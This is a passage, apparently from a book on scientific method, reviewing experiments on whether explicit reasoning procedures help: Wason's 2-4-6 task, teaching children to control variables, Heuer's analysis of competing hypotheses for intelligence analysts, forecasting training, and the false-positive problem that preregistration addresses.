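Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule he had in mind. To discover it, each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, called triples, with a reason for each. Wason said whether each triple followed the rule. Students announced a rule when they felt highly confident of it. If it was wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

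One first-year student tried 1, 3, 5, because she thought each number was two more than the last. Wason said it followed the rule. She tried 16, 18, 20 and then 99, 101, 103, and got the same answer. She wrote that the numbers "can hardly have any other connection" and announced that the rule was to add two each time. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

All her triples followed both rules, so she could not tell from them which was right. The triple 1, 2, 10 would have shown that hers was wrong, because it broke her rule and Wason would have accepted it. She next announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. After three more triples she announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third, which is the same rule in different words. She gave up when her 45 minutes ran out.

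Only 6 of the 29 students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tried eight triples on average, compared with fewer than four for the students who first announced a wrong rule. One of the six also started with a narrow guess, that the first number had to divide into the others. But she then tried 2, 5, 10, which breaks that rule, and dropped the guess when Wason accepted the triple. Of the 22 students who first announced a wrong rule, 15 had never tried a triple that conflicted with the reasons they had given.

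The puzzle is a little unfair. Wason asked the students to use as few triples as they could, which discourages checking, and he admitted that people used to number puzzles may expect only one possible answer. There was also no penalty for announcing a wrong rule. Thirteen students announced exactly one wrong rule, and ten of them got the right rule on their next attempt, so the first announcement may have been their most useful test.

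### Telling people to refute their own guesses

An obvious remedy is to tell people, as Popper told scientists, to try to refute their own ideas. Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney, psychologists at Bowling Green State University, studied this in the late 1970s with a more elaborate task. People fired particles across a computer screen and tried to work out what governed the particles' movement. They mostly chose experiments likely to agree with their hypothesis, though they usually gave it up if a result contradicted it. Telling people to look for refutations did not make them better at finding the laws.

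Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) then ran four experiments with Wason's puzzle. In the first, they told people to try to refute their guesses. People readily did so but found the rule no more efficiently. In the second, they waited until each person had a firm hypothesis before mentioning refutation, which made no difference either. In the third, they taught people to keep several hypotheses in mind at every step, a method that the physicist John Platt had recommended to scientists under the name "strong inference". These people did worse.

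Someone could follow the advice and gain nothing. Suppose she thinks that the numbers rise by two, and tries to refute this with 9, 5, 1. She expects a no, gets one, and keeps her guess. Three different numbers can be put in six orders, and only one of them rises, as the real rule requires, so a person who breaks her own pattern carelessly will usually get a no. Considering several hypotheses may not help either if they are all too narrow. Someone who tests "even numbers rising by two" against "rising by two" and "multiples of the first number" is choosing among three wrong answers, which was also the danger in Bacon's method of rejection.

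Gorman and Gorman (1984), in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, got a better result. They told some people to try to refute their guesses, told others to try to confirm them, and gave the rest no strategy. The first group solved the puzzle significantly more often and obtained more results that contradicted their guesses.

Gorman and Gorman think the important difference from the earlier experiments was that nobody learned whether a guess was right until the end. In Wason's version, the experimenter tells people when they announce a wrong rule, whether or not they were given instructions, which leaves less for the instructions to add. Having to wait for an answer may also have encouraged people to check their guesses. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, say that people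 test more widely when they have enough tests and no pressure to judge quickly. If Gorman and Gorman are right, the advice should help more in research than in most of these experiments, because scientists have no experimenter to tell them when they are wrong. But this explanation rests on comparing separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

The gain also disappeared when the rule was harder to find. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses*, changed the rule to "three different numbers". People told to refute their guesses proposed more triples that conflicted with those guesses, but they didn't solve the puzzle significantly more often. Almost every triple follows this rule, since only about 3% of triples picked at random from 1 to 100 contain a repeat. A solver can refute one narrow guess after another until she arrives at "any three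 numbers". No triple conflicts with that guess, so she can't test it by trying one that does. She has to think of trying a triple like 4, 4, 7, and the advice to seek refutations gives her no reason to.

### Looking for two rules instead of one

In their fourth experiment, Tweney and colleagues asked people to find two rules. Triples that fit Wason's old rule were called "Dax" and all the others "Med", so "Dax" gave the same information as "yes" had, and "Med" the same as "no". Many more people succeeded. Ball and Gale (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, put the usual success rate at about 20% for the standard puzzle and over 60% for the version with two rules. In the harder puzzle, where the rule was "three different numbers", Gorman and colleagues found that 88% of the people who looked for two rules succeeded, compared with 21% of a control group.

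The improvement did not come from people learning to refute themselves. According to Klayman and Ha, people with two rules to find made even fewer tests that they expected to fail, because they looked for examples of both Dax and Med. Someone who thinks that Dax means "rising by two" might try 1, 2, 10 as an example of Med and be told that it is Dax. She was trying to confirm her idea of Med, but the answer refutes her idea of Dax. Tweney and colleagues suggested that people could now learn something about the second rule from a result that had once looked like a mere mistake.

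A second rule helps much less when its example doesn't make the relevant difference clear. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) describes experiments by Maggie Gale and Linden Ball in which everyone saw 2, 4, 6 as an example of Dax, but the example of Med varied. About 75% of people found the rule when the Med example was 6, 4, 2, compared with about 34% when it was 9, 8, 1 and only about 20% when it was 4, 4, 4. The triple 6, 4, 2 differs from 2, 4, 6 only in the order of its numbers, so the order must matter, by the same reasoning as Mill's method of difference, although here the experimenter chose the case.

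Branchini and colleagues turned this into a procedure that people can follow by themselves. The solver lists the properties of 2, 4, 6 one at a time, writes down the opposite of each, and uses the opposite to make a triple. She might write "even" and "odd" and try 3, 5, 7, then write "rising" and "falling" and try 6, 4, 2. The researchers randomly assigned 180 people to learn this procedure, to learn only to list the properties, or to get no training. They taught both procedures with sets of shapes to avoid giving hints about numbers. Within three attempts, 78% of the people who used opposites found the rule, compared with 38% of those who only listed properties and 37% of those without training.

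This explicit method, which people followed step by step as they reasoned, doubled their success. It may have worked where "try to refute your guess" failed because it told people which triple to try next. But it suits this puzzle unusually well, since the answer is one half of a familiar pair of opposites. Writing down the opposite of everything he knew about Uranus would not have helped Le Verrier find Neptune.

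### When a test that should succeed is the better one

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, at the University of Chicago, thought that psychologists had drawn the wrong lesson from Wason's puzzle. They called a test positive if the hypothesis predicts that the case will have the property in question, and negative if it predicts that the case won't. If you think the rule is that the numbers rise by two, 6, 8, 10 is a positive test and 2, 4, 7 is a negative one. People mostly make positive tests. Wason had designed his puzzle so that positive tests could never refute the usual first guess, but Klayman and Ha showed that in many ordinary situations they are much more likely than negative tests to refute a hypothesis.

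They gave schizophrenia as an example, which affects less than 1% of people. Suppose, to make the arithmetic easy, that it affects exactly 1%, so that 100 people in a town of 10,000 have it. A researcher has a hypothesis about which combination of family history and health leads to schizophrenia. The hypothesis picks out 100 people, and it is right about half of them:

| | Has schizophrenia | Does not | Total |
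|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis says yes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Hypothesis says no | 50 | 9,850 | 9,900 |

If the researcher does a positive test, meaning she examines someone the hypothesis picks out, she has a 50% chance of finding that the hypothesis is wrong. If she examines someone it doesn't pick out, the chance is only 50 in 9,900, or about 1 in 200. The positive test is therefore 99 times as likely to refute her hypothesis.

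A better hypothesis would give the same ratio. If it were right about 90 of the 100 people it picked out, it would also miss 10 people who had the illness. A positive test would then have a 10 in 100 chance of finding a mistake, and a negative test 10 in 9,900. Whenever a hypothesis picks out as many cases as really exist, it wrongly includes as many cases as it misses, and the mistakes are easier to find in the smaller group. So positive tests are better at finding mistakes as long as the property belongs to fewer than half of all cases and the hypothesis picks out about the right number.

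The usual guess in Wason's puzzle covers far too few triples. Of the million triples of numbers from 1 to 100, 161,700 rise and only 96 rise by two each time. Real investigators can make the same mistake if the first few cases they see happen to be alike, as 2, 4 and 6 are alike in being even and evenly spaced. But they can often look at more cases that are known to fit, which Wason's students could not do. The researcher can take people who already have schizophrenia and check whether her hypothesis would have picked them out. In the example it misses half of them, so each person she checks has a 50% chance of revealing a mistake. She would otherwise have to look for the same mistakes among 9,900 people. If Wason had given his students another example of the rule, such as 1, 7, 23, it would have refuted most of their wrong guesses at once.

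The advice to seek refutation can therefore mean testing cases where the hypothesis predicts that nothing will happen, or testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong. Popper meant the second, but many experimenters measured the first. These are the same cases in the 2-4-6 puzzle, but they are nearly opposite in the search for the causes of a rare illness, where a researcher who followed the first meaning would spend years examining healthy people.

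Even in its second sense the rule is incomplete, since a person needs some idea of how common the property is to tell which cases are most likely to prove her wrong. She also needs to know which mistakes matter. Klayman and Ha point out that an employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check up on those he judged competent, whereas a doctor dealing with a dangerous infection should recheck the patients who seemed free of it.

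This is a fair example of the argument from criticism. Psychologists had stated the rule they tested people against, so Klayman and Ha could examine it and find the fault. Finding it took 27 years, though, and the corrected rule is harder to teach.

### Teaching children to vary one thing at a time

Psychologists who study children have mostly tested a simpler rule, which they call the control-of-variables strategy. To find out whether something makes a difference, you change it and keep everything else the same. This is Mill's method of difference, turned into an instruction for designing experiments.

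Chen and Klahr (1999), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, taught 87 American children aged about seven to ten to change one variable at a time. Some began with springs, and had to find out what makes a spring stretch further. The springs were long or short, wide or narrow, and made of thick or thin wire, and the children could hang a heavy or a light weight on each. A child who hangs a heavy weight on a long spring and a light weight on a short one learns nothing definite about length. Others began with balls rolling down ramps or objects sinking in water.

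Chen and Klahr assigned the children at random to three groups. They explained the strategy to 30 children, with examples of good and bad comparisons, and also asked them why they had set up each test that way and whether they could "tell for sure" from the result. Another 30 children got the questions without the explanation, and 27 got neither. The children who had the explanation learned to make fair comparisons and kept making them when they changed tasks, such as from springs to ramps. The questions alone did not improve the children's experiments. On a written test of quite different problems seven months later, older children were better than younger ones at using what they had learned.

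Chen and Klahr expected the explanation to help because a child who designs a bad experiment gets no sign that anything is wrong, since a spring stretches whether or not the comparison was fair. Practice without teaching can be slow for the same reason. Chen and Klahr cite a study by Deanna Kuhn and colleagues in which people worked on such problems for 20 sessions over ten weeks. Afterwards, fewer than 75% of the adults' conclusions were valid, and fewer than 25% of the nine- and ten-year-olds' were.

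In 2004, David Klahr and Milena Nigam compared teaching with discovery in an experiment with 112 children aged about eight to ten. One group watched a teacher compare good and bad experiments with ramps and explain the difference. The other group designed their own experiments with the same ramps for the same length of time, without explanations or feedback. Afterwards, 77% of the children who had been taught designed at least three fair comparisons out of four, compared with 23% of the others.

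Advocates of discovery learning argue that children who work out a method for themselves understand it better and use it more widely. Klahr and Nigam tested this by asking the children, a week later, to criticise posters from a science fair. Those who had discovered the method did no better than those who had been taught it. If anything, the comparison favoured discovery, since the few children who discovered the method alone were probably among the quickest in their group.

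In *Teaching the control-of-variables strategy*, Schwichow, Croker and colleagues (2016) combined 72 such studies, covering 5,355 students. Students who were taught the strategy did 0.61 standard deviations better than the others, enough to move an average student to about the 73rd percentile. The researchers left out 11 of the 237 comparisons because their results were implausibly large; including them would have raised the figure to 0.77.

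It made no difference whether the teacher stated the rule, which is their most awkward finding for advocates of explicit method. The advantage was 0.58 in studies where teachers stated it and 0.65 where they didn't. Teaching worked better when teachers demonstrated good experiments, and when they got students to notice that a bad one proved nothing. In one study, a teacher asked which of two balls would bounce higher, then dropped them from different heights until the students objected. The average advantage was 0.80 in studies that used this technique and 0.53 in the rest.

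Schwichow and colleagues suggest that even young children have some idea of a fair test and need to be reminded to use it. Kuhn and Dean (2005), in *Is Developing Scientific Thinking All About Learning to Control Variables?*, found something similar among low-performing eleven- and twelve-year-olds. They suggested only that the children try to find out about one factor at a time, and the children began to keep the other factors constant. As with Dax and Med, changing what people were trying to find out improved their tests.

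These results don't make the stated rule useless. The comparison is between studies that differed in many other ways, whereas Chen and Klahr, and Klahr and Nigam, both assigned children at random and found a clear benefit from explaining. Teachers who never stated the rule also followed it when they chose which bad experiments to show, so the method was explicit for them even if it wasn't for their students.

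### From the classroom to research

Instruction in method makes people better investigators only if they apply what they learned to new problems and keep applying it. Schwichow and colleagues found that students did about as well on tests with new content as on tests with the material from their lessons. There is little evidence on whether the benefit lasts, because 87% of the comparisons come from tests on the last day of teaching or the day after. The few studies that followed up a year or more later show that the benefit can disappear completely.

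Schwichow and colleagues also note that students, and even some adults, reason poorly about experiments when the evidence conflicts with what they already believe. Scientists most need a method in that situation, as Millikan did when he measured the charge on a drop as 0.6 of an electron's. Wason thought that people could learn scientific method, but that their readiness to use it on an unfamiliar problem depended on their willingness to see their own ideas fail.

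Wason's own results are weak evidence that education helps. None of his 11 first-year students got the rule right at the first attempt, but 6 of the 18 older ones did. If year of study made no difference, all six would be older students only about one time in 25. The students were studying psychology, so the older ones had presumably learned more about experiments. But Wason wasn't looking for this pattern, and he found no difference between students with arts and science backgrounds.

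Chen and Klahr come closest to providing evidence about investigators. The children who learned to make fair comparisons got better at finding things out, not just at a test of method. They understood more about springs, ramps and sinking objects because their experiments now gave them reliable answers.

This counts against Medawar's suggestion that scientific method need not be taught, at least for beginners. He may still have been right about scientists, who had all learned, in a laboratory if not in a course, to control variables as these children were taught to do. Chen and Klahr also told the children which four features of a spring might matter. Whewell accused Mill of skipping the step of identifying such features, which can take years in a new field.

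Working scientists also need to know when to break the rule. Suppose a dry field yields one tonne of wheat per hectare, and still yields one tonne if a farmer adds only water or only fertiliser, but three tonnes if he adds both. An experimenter who starts with the dry field and changes one thing at a time will conclude that neither makes a difference. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who worked on crop trials, wrote in 1926 that the advice to ask nature one question at a time was "wholly mistaken". He recommended trying the factors in combination, which for the children's springs would mean 16 set-ups.

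## Intelligence analysts and forecasters: trials of written reasoning procedures

Intelligence analysts usually can't run experiments. They have to judge what a foreign government intends from incomplete information, some of it planted, and may never learn whether they were right. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles on this problem that he wrote for his CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. Jack Davis, who wrote the book's introduction, thought Heuer's message came down to two sentences, one of which is that analysts "should be self-conscious about their reasoning processes". Heuer meant "self-conscious" in Quine's sense of "deliberate".

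### Heuer's matrix

Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer that seems likeliest, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. They overlook that the same evidence often supports other answers too, as Wason's students did with 2, 4, 6. Comparing all the answers at once is hard, because few people can keep several hypotheses and a dozen facts in mind. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* therefore describes a way to do it on paper:

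1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, with help from colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence, including your own assumptions and anything that should have happened under some hypothesis but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
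4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Go down each column and try to reject the hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Ask what would change if the few items that decide the matter were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. Write down which future events would change your mind.

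Heuer's example is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He made up the evidence. This is a shortened version:

| Evidence | No retaliation | Minor attacks | A major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein says he will not retaliate | + | + | + |
| Iraq does not want another war (assumption) | + | + | − |
| Radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents have increased | − | + | + |
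| Saddam would lose too much face by doing nothing (assumption) | − − | + | + |
| Number of minuses | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Saddam's statement is useless as evidence because he might say it whatever he was planning. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. The last row counts most against "no retaliation", but it is only an assumption. An analyst who came to doubt both that assumption and the radio evidence would have nothing left against "no retaliation".

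Heuer wanted the analyst, not the matrix, to make the final decision. He expected the procedure to curb confirmation bias and leave an "audit trail" for colleagues. He also thought analysts who had practised it could absorb the main ideas into their ordinary thinking and would need all eight steps only for very controversial questions.

Agencies adopted such techniques widely after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2004 US law made them compulsory. A 2009 US government handbook said Heuer's method "has proved to be a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but cited no evidence.

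### A trial with four tribes

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly chose half to take a half-day course in the method and then use it on a problem. The others tackled the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the analysts' written work. The two papers describe the same experiment, so they count as one trial.

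The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the region's people, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts also knew how common twelve traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the man had. For example, he was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango.

This problem has a right answer if the traits are independent of one another. The calculation multiplies each tribe's share of the population by the chance that one of its members would match the man on each trait, then scales the results to add up to 100%. The man has an 8% chance of being Acanda, 15% Bango, 46% Conda and 31% Dengo.

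| | With Heuer's method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

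(The numbers in the last column vary because the researchers could not judge everybody's workings.)

Both groups did badly, though better than random numbers, which would have been off by 33 points. The difference in error between the groups could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a 2-point improvement with the method to an 11-point worsening, so the method is unlikely to have helped much.

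The method did make analysts much better at judging which traits were informative. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the traits' real usefulness, compared with 0.17 for analysts who didn't use it. But this didn't lead to better answers. Among analysts without the method, those who rated the traits well also gave more accurate probabilities, while among those who used it, the quality of their ratings was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their probabilities.

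Heuer's method suited the problem poorly. Suppose an analyst follows its rules in a sensible way, giving a tribe −2 for each trait on which only 10% of its members would match the man, −1 where 25% would, and 0 where more would. All four tribes then score −7. As this would suggest, 20 of the 25 analysts who used the method ended with ties, compared with 3 of the 16 others whose rankings could be determined. The method also has no step for the tribes' shares of the population. Without them, even an exact calculation puts the Acanda first, at 36%, when they are actually the least likely.

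Mandel and colleagues answer such complaints by saying that real intelligence problems are murkier, and that they see no reason why the method should work better on them. This isn't quite convincing, because Heuer designed the method for analysts who overlook hypotheses or cling to a favourite. In this trial the page listed all four hypotheses, and nobody had any reason to start with a favourite.

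### Adjusting and averaging the answers

Researchers can correct some errors without asking the analyst to do anything. If an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, when it should be 100%. Mandel and colleagues made the smallest changes that would bring such answers to 100%, which here means taking 5 points off each. This cut the average error of all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the two groups, so the extra error of those who used Heuer's method came mostly from their inflated totals.

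Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut the error to 9 points, 61% below where it started. Averaging the answers of just three analysts achieved most of this gain.

Some much simpler methods would have done as well. Ignoring the evidence and giving each tribe 25% would have been off by 13.5 points on average, less than the typical analyst after adjustment. Giving each tribe its share of the population would have been off by 9.5, about the same as all 50 analysts combined. So the adjustment mostly removed an obvious mistake. Averaging probably did more, because the analysts' averages came closer to putting the tribes in the right order as more people were added. Averaging random numbers also reduces error, but it doesn't improve the order.

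### What may do harm

Mandel and colleagues object most to the rule that only evidence against a hypothesis counts. Suppose four pieces of evidence fit hypothesis A very well and a fifth counts strongly against it, while none of the five has much to do with hypothesis B, though one counts weakly against it. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B wins. Heuer took the idea of rejecting hypotheses from scientific method, but the rule favours hypotheses that predict very little, which is the opposite of what Popper wanted. Popper's rule works for universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, but one odd report doesn't refute "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon".

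The rule also leaves out how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Suppose an analyst would see an item of evidence 90% of the time if A were true and 50% of the time if B were. She would probably mark it as consistent with both, so it would count for nothing. But it multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.8, and five independent items like it would multiply them by about 19.

However, this rule can't explain much of what went wrong in the trial, because most of the trained analysts ignored it. It is the step that differs most from how people usually weigh evidence, and they didn't follow it despite a half-day course and written instructions. Only 5 of the 25 who used the method counted just the evidence against each tribe, and 19 counted the evidence on both sides, as most of the untrained analysts did.

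The scoring itself is a more likely cause. Heuer's method doesn't define "inconsistent", or how inconsistent something must be to get −2, so analysts who agree about the evidence can reach different conclusions. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A and three count more heavily against B. All of them give A a total of −5. The first readily gives −2, so B gets −6 and loses. The second is more reluctant and gives B two −2s and a −1, which makes a tie. The third hardly ever gives −2, so B gets −3 and wins.

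An analyst may also shift her threshold from one row to the next, as nearly all those who used the method did in Dhami and colleagues' study. The researchers could check the scoring of 34 people across both groups. Five scored the evidence consistently, and four of them chose the right tribe, compared with 9 of the other 29. Five people are too few to be sure, but this suggests that a rule helps more if people can apply it the same way each time.

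Heuer's version was less rigid than some later ones. He called the count of minuses "only a rough ranking" and suggested that analysts could fill each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true, which is needed for an exact calculation.

### Later tests of the method

In the trial with the tribes, analysts had exact percentages, which they rarely have at work. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence included a background check, in which one answer might be described as "likely", for example, and two informants with official reliability ratings. There was no right answer, so they tested whether people were consistent, such as whether they gave the same answer to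 two mirror-image cases. People who used Heuer's method did no better on any of the tests. However, they were not trained analysts, and they learned the method from one slide and some on-screen prompts.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Daniel Irwin, in which people gave less coherent probabilities after using the method than before, and the average of their answers was less accurate. Participants also tended to count two pieces of evidence that always went together as if they were independent. They also describe an experiment in which Martha Whitesmith found that the method did not reduce confirmation bias.

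Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested the layout of the matrix alone on 161 staff and students at a British university. People given Heuer's layout were no less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than people given a plain paragraph. Turning the matrix on its side, with a row for each hypothesis, did reduce this tendency. Dhami and colleagues also found that most of the Dutch military analysts they tested didn't have this bias, so agencies may have been trying to correct a bias that many of their staff don't have.

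### An hour of training in forecasting

In 2011 a research agency of the American intelligence services began a four-year forecasting tournament between five university teams. Participants estimated the probabilities of events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the team's success to training, teamwork, grouping the best forecasters into elite teams, and statistical methods for combining forecasts.

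The project also tested the training separately by randomly assigning people to receive it or not. The course took less than an hour and mainly advised forecasters to begin with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. To estimate whether a president will fall from power this year, for example, a forecaster should first ask how often presidents in similar positions fall in a year, then adjust for what is special about this one. Forecasters also learned to adjust their estimates to match the strength of new evidence, average independent estimates, and watch for common biases. Later versions added advice about politics, such as finding out who holds power and what they want.

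The tournament used Brier scores to measure the accuracy of forecasts. The score is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't). If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of a missile test and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. If there is no test, the score is (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.3)² = 0.98. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

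Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score (lower is better). If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says so can expect 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42, while one who claims to be certain can expect 0.3 × 2 = 0.60. The tournament averaged each score over all the days a question was open.

| Tournament | Average score without training | Average score with training | Improvement |
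|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The improvement was statistically significant every year. For scale, a forecaster who answers only yes-or-no questions, always gives 70% to the likelier answer and is right 70% of the time would score 0.42. To score 0.38, she would have to say 75% and be right that often. This is a modest gain, but a large one for an hour's work, particularly since the participants in the first two years were above average in intelligence and political knowledge (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*).

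In the final year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to justify each forecast. Forecasts that cited a comparison class were the most accurate. On a scale that adjusts for question difficulty, where lower is better, they averaged 0.17, compared with 0.37 for forecasts by trained people who ticked no boxes and 0.49 for forecasts by untrained people. Citing the political principles was not associated with better forecasts.

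This doesn't prove that comparison classes caused the improvement. Forecasters chose whether to use them, and perhaps the better ones did so more often. Forecasts that cited a review of past mistakes were the least accurate, presumably because people review their mistakes after making some. Forecasters cited comparison classes in fewer than one in ten explanations, so unless they often used them without saying so, something else in the course must have helped too.

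Part of the benefit may have come from effort. In three of the four years, trained people returned to the same question noticeably more often, and those who did so were more accurate. The comparison group took no course, so the experiment can't separate the effect of what the course taught from the effect of the encouragement it gave. The results also cover only people who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year. If the training made weaker forecasters more likely to drop out, it would look more effective than it was.

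### Why the results differ

The forecasting course taught people to start from how common something is, which was the most useful information in the problem with the tribes. Heuer's method leaves this step out. The course also required much less work, since forecasters only had to remember a few principles and apply those that seemed relevant, while an analyst with four tribes and twelve traits had to fill in 48 cells. Forecasters weighed the evidence using their own judgment, whereas Heuer's method replaces that judgment with a tally, although the analyst can overrule the result. Statistical adjustment interferes even less than the course, since it happens after the analyst has finished and corrects only a mistake that anybody can recognise.

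Feedback could matter as well. The forecasters saw their scores and rank over dozens of questions, whereas the analysts did one problem and got no score. But the untrained forecasters had the same feedback, and people who came back for another year without training were not significantly better than newcomers. Feedback may help people use their training, but they don't seem to have learned much from feedback alone.

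One result from the first year doesn't fully fit this explanation. Half of the trained forecasters took a different course, similar to what intelligence agencies already taught, and it worked as well as the course on probability. It taught people to question their assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases, but also to keep their probabilities consistent with one another, which Heuer's method doesn't teach.

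The two experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. An earlier experiment by Mandel suggests that the content of the procedure matters even when analysts get no scores from a tournament. He asked analysts for the probabilities of two rival hypotheses, and then which one was correct. Only 53% chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable in all eight problems. After brief training in drawing a tree of numbers, 83% did. For the captured man, such a tree might start with 1,000 people from the region. Of these, 50 are Acanda, 5 of whom are under 40, and 300 are Conda, 270 of whom are under 40. Like Heuer's method, this is a written, step-by-step procedure, but it keeps the tribes' sizes and the strength of the evidence in view.

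### Whether a written analysis helps colleagues

Heuer's method might still be worth using if it helped other people find mistakes. He wrote that colleagues who disagree with a conclusion can use the matrix to find exactly where they differ. This is the argument from criticism at the review stage, which doesn't require the method to improve the analyst's own reasoning.

Dhami and colleagues report little evidence for the method. The one experiment they describe, from 2008, had nine groups of three students. All of the groups used a shared version of the method, so there was no group without it for comparison. Confirmation bias remained in every group.

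The trial with the tribes provides mixed, indirect evidence on whether the method helps colleagues follow an analyst's reasoning. Nine of the 25 analysts who used the method reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, so a colleague who trusted the matrix would have misunderstood how they got there. On the other hand, the researchers could see the mismatch only because the analysts had written everything down. But the analysts without the method also had to explain in writing which evidence mattered and why they had rejected the other tribes, and 16 of the 25 drew a matrix without being asked. Asking people to show their reasons may therefore give reviewers much of what they need, without prescribing how to combine the evidence.

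A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could plant the same mistake in a set of Heuer's matrices and in a set of ordinary written explanations, give them to experienced analysts to review, and count how many find it in each format.

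## Preregistration: fixing the analysis before seeing the data

An analyst who fills in one of Heuer's matrices has usually seen the evidence already, and can change the marks until the answer looks right. Experimenters can do much the same with their statistical analyses. To prevent this, reformers in medicine and psychology ask experimenters to preregister their hypotheses and plan of analysis before they see any data.

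### A song that makes people younger

Most psychologists call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A researcher who tests for an effect that doesn't exist therefore has a 5% chance of finding it anyway, which statisticians call a false positive. But she rarely runs only one test. Suppose she measures five unrelated things, none of which her treatment affects. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all five do is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%, which leaves about a 23% chance of at least one false positive. If she reports only the test that worked, her readers will think the risk was 5%.

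To show how far this can go, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, presented statistically significant evidence that listening to a song made people younger, which is impossible. They reported that 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental that came free with Windows 7, then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 4% of the time).

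Everything in that report was true, but it left a lot out. The study included 34 students and a third song, the children's song "Hot Potato". The students answered a dozen questions, including the square root of 100 and how much they would enjoy eating at a diner. The researchers checked the results after roughly every ten students and had no plan for when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the age gap was less than a year and far from statistically significant.

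Simmons and colleagues then simulated thousands of experiments in which there was nothing to find, and counted how often a researcher would find something if she allowed herself some common freedoms:

| What the researcher allows herself | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| One planned test | 5% |
| Two related measures, tested separately or averaged | 9.5% |
| Ten more people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
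| Taking account of sex, or not | 11.7% |
| Three groups, with the option of dropping one | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

The four freedoms combine into as many as 72 analyses (3 × 2 × 3 × 4). If these were independent, a researcher who tried them all would get at least one false positive about 98% of the time. They overlap heavily because they use the same people, but she is still more likely than not to find an effect that isn't there.

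None of this requires dishonesty, and the researcher may not notice she is doing it. Simmons and colleagues looked at about 30 articles and found that the cut-off for discarding reaction times as too slow ranged from one second to five. Each of these cut-offs is defensible, so a researcher who tries two and keeps the one that gives a significant result can sincerely believe she chose it on its merits.

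The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in 2013 that a researcher can raise her chance of a false positive even if she runs only one test. Suppose she tries a new way of teaching fractions. She sees that the girls improved and the boys didn't, thinks of a good reason why the method should suit girls, and runs her test on the girls. If the boys had improved instead, she would have thought of a reason for that and tested the boys. She had two chances of a false positive, though she never felt that she was searching.

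### Recording the plan

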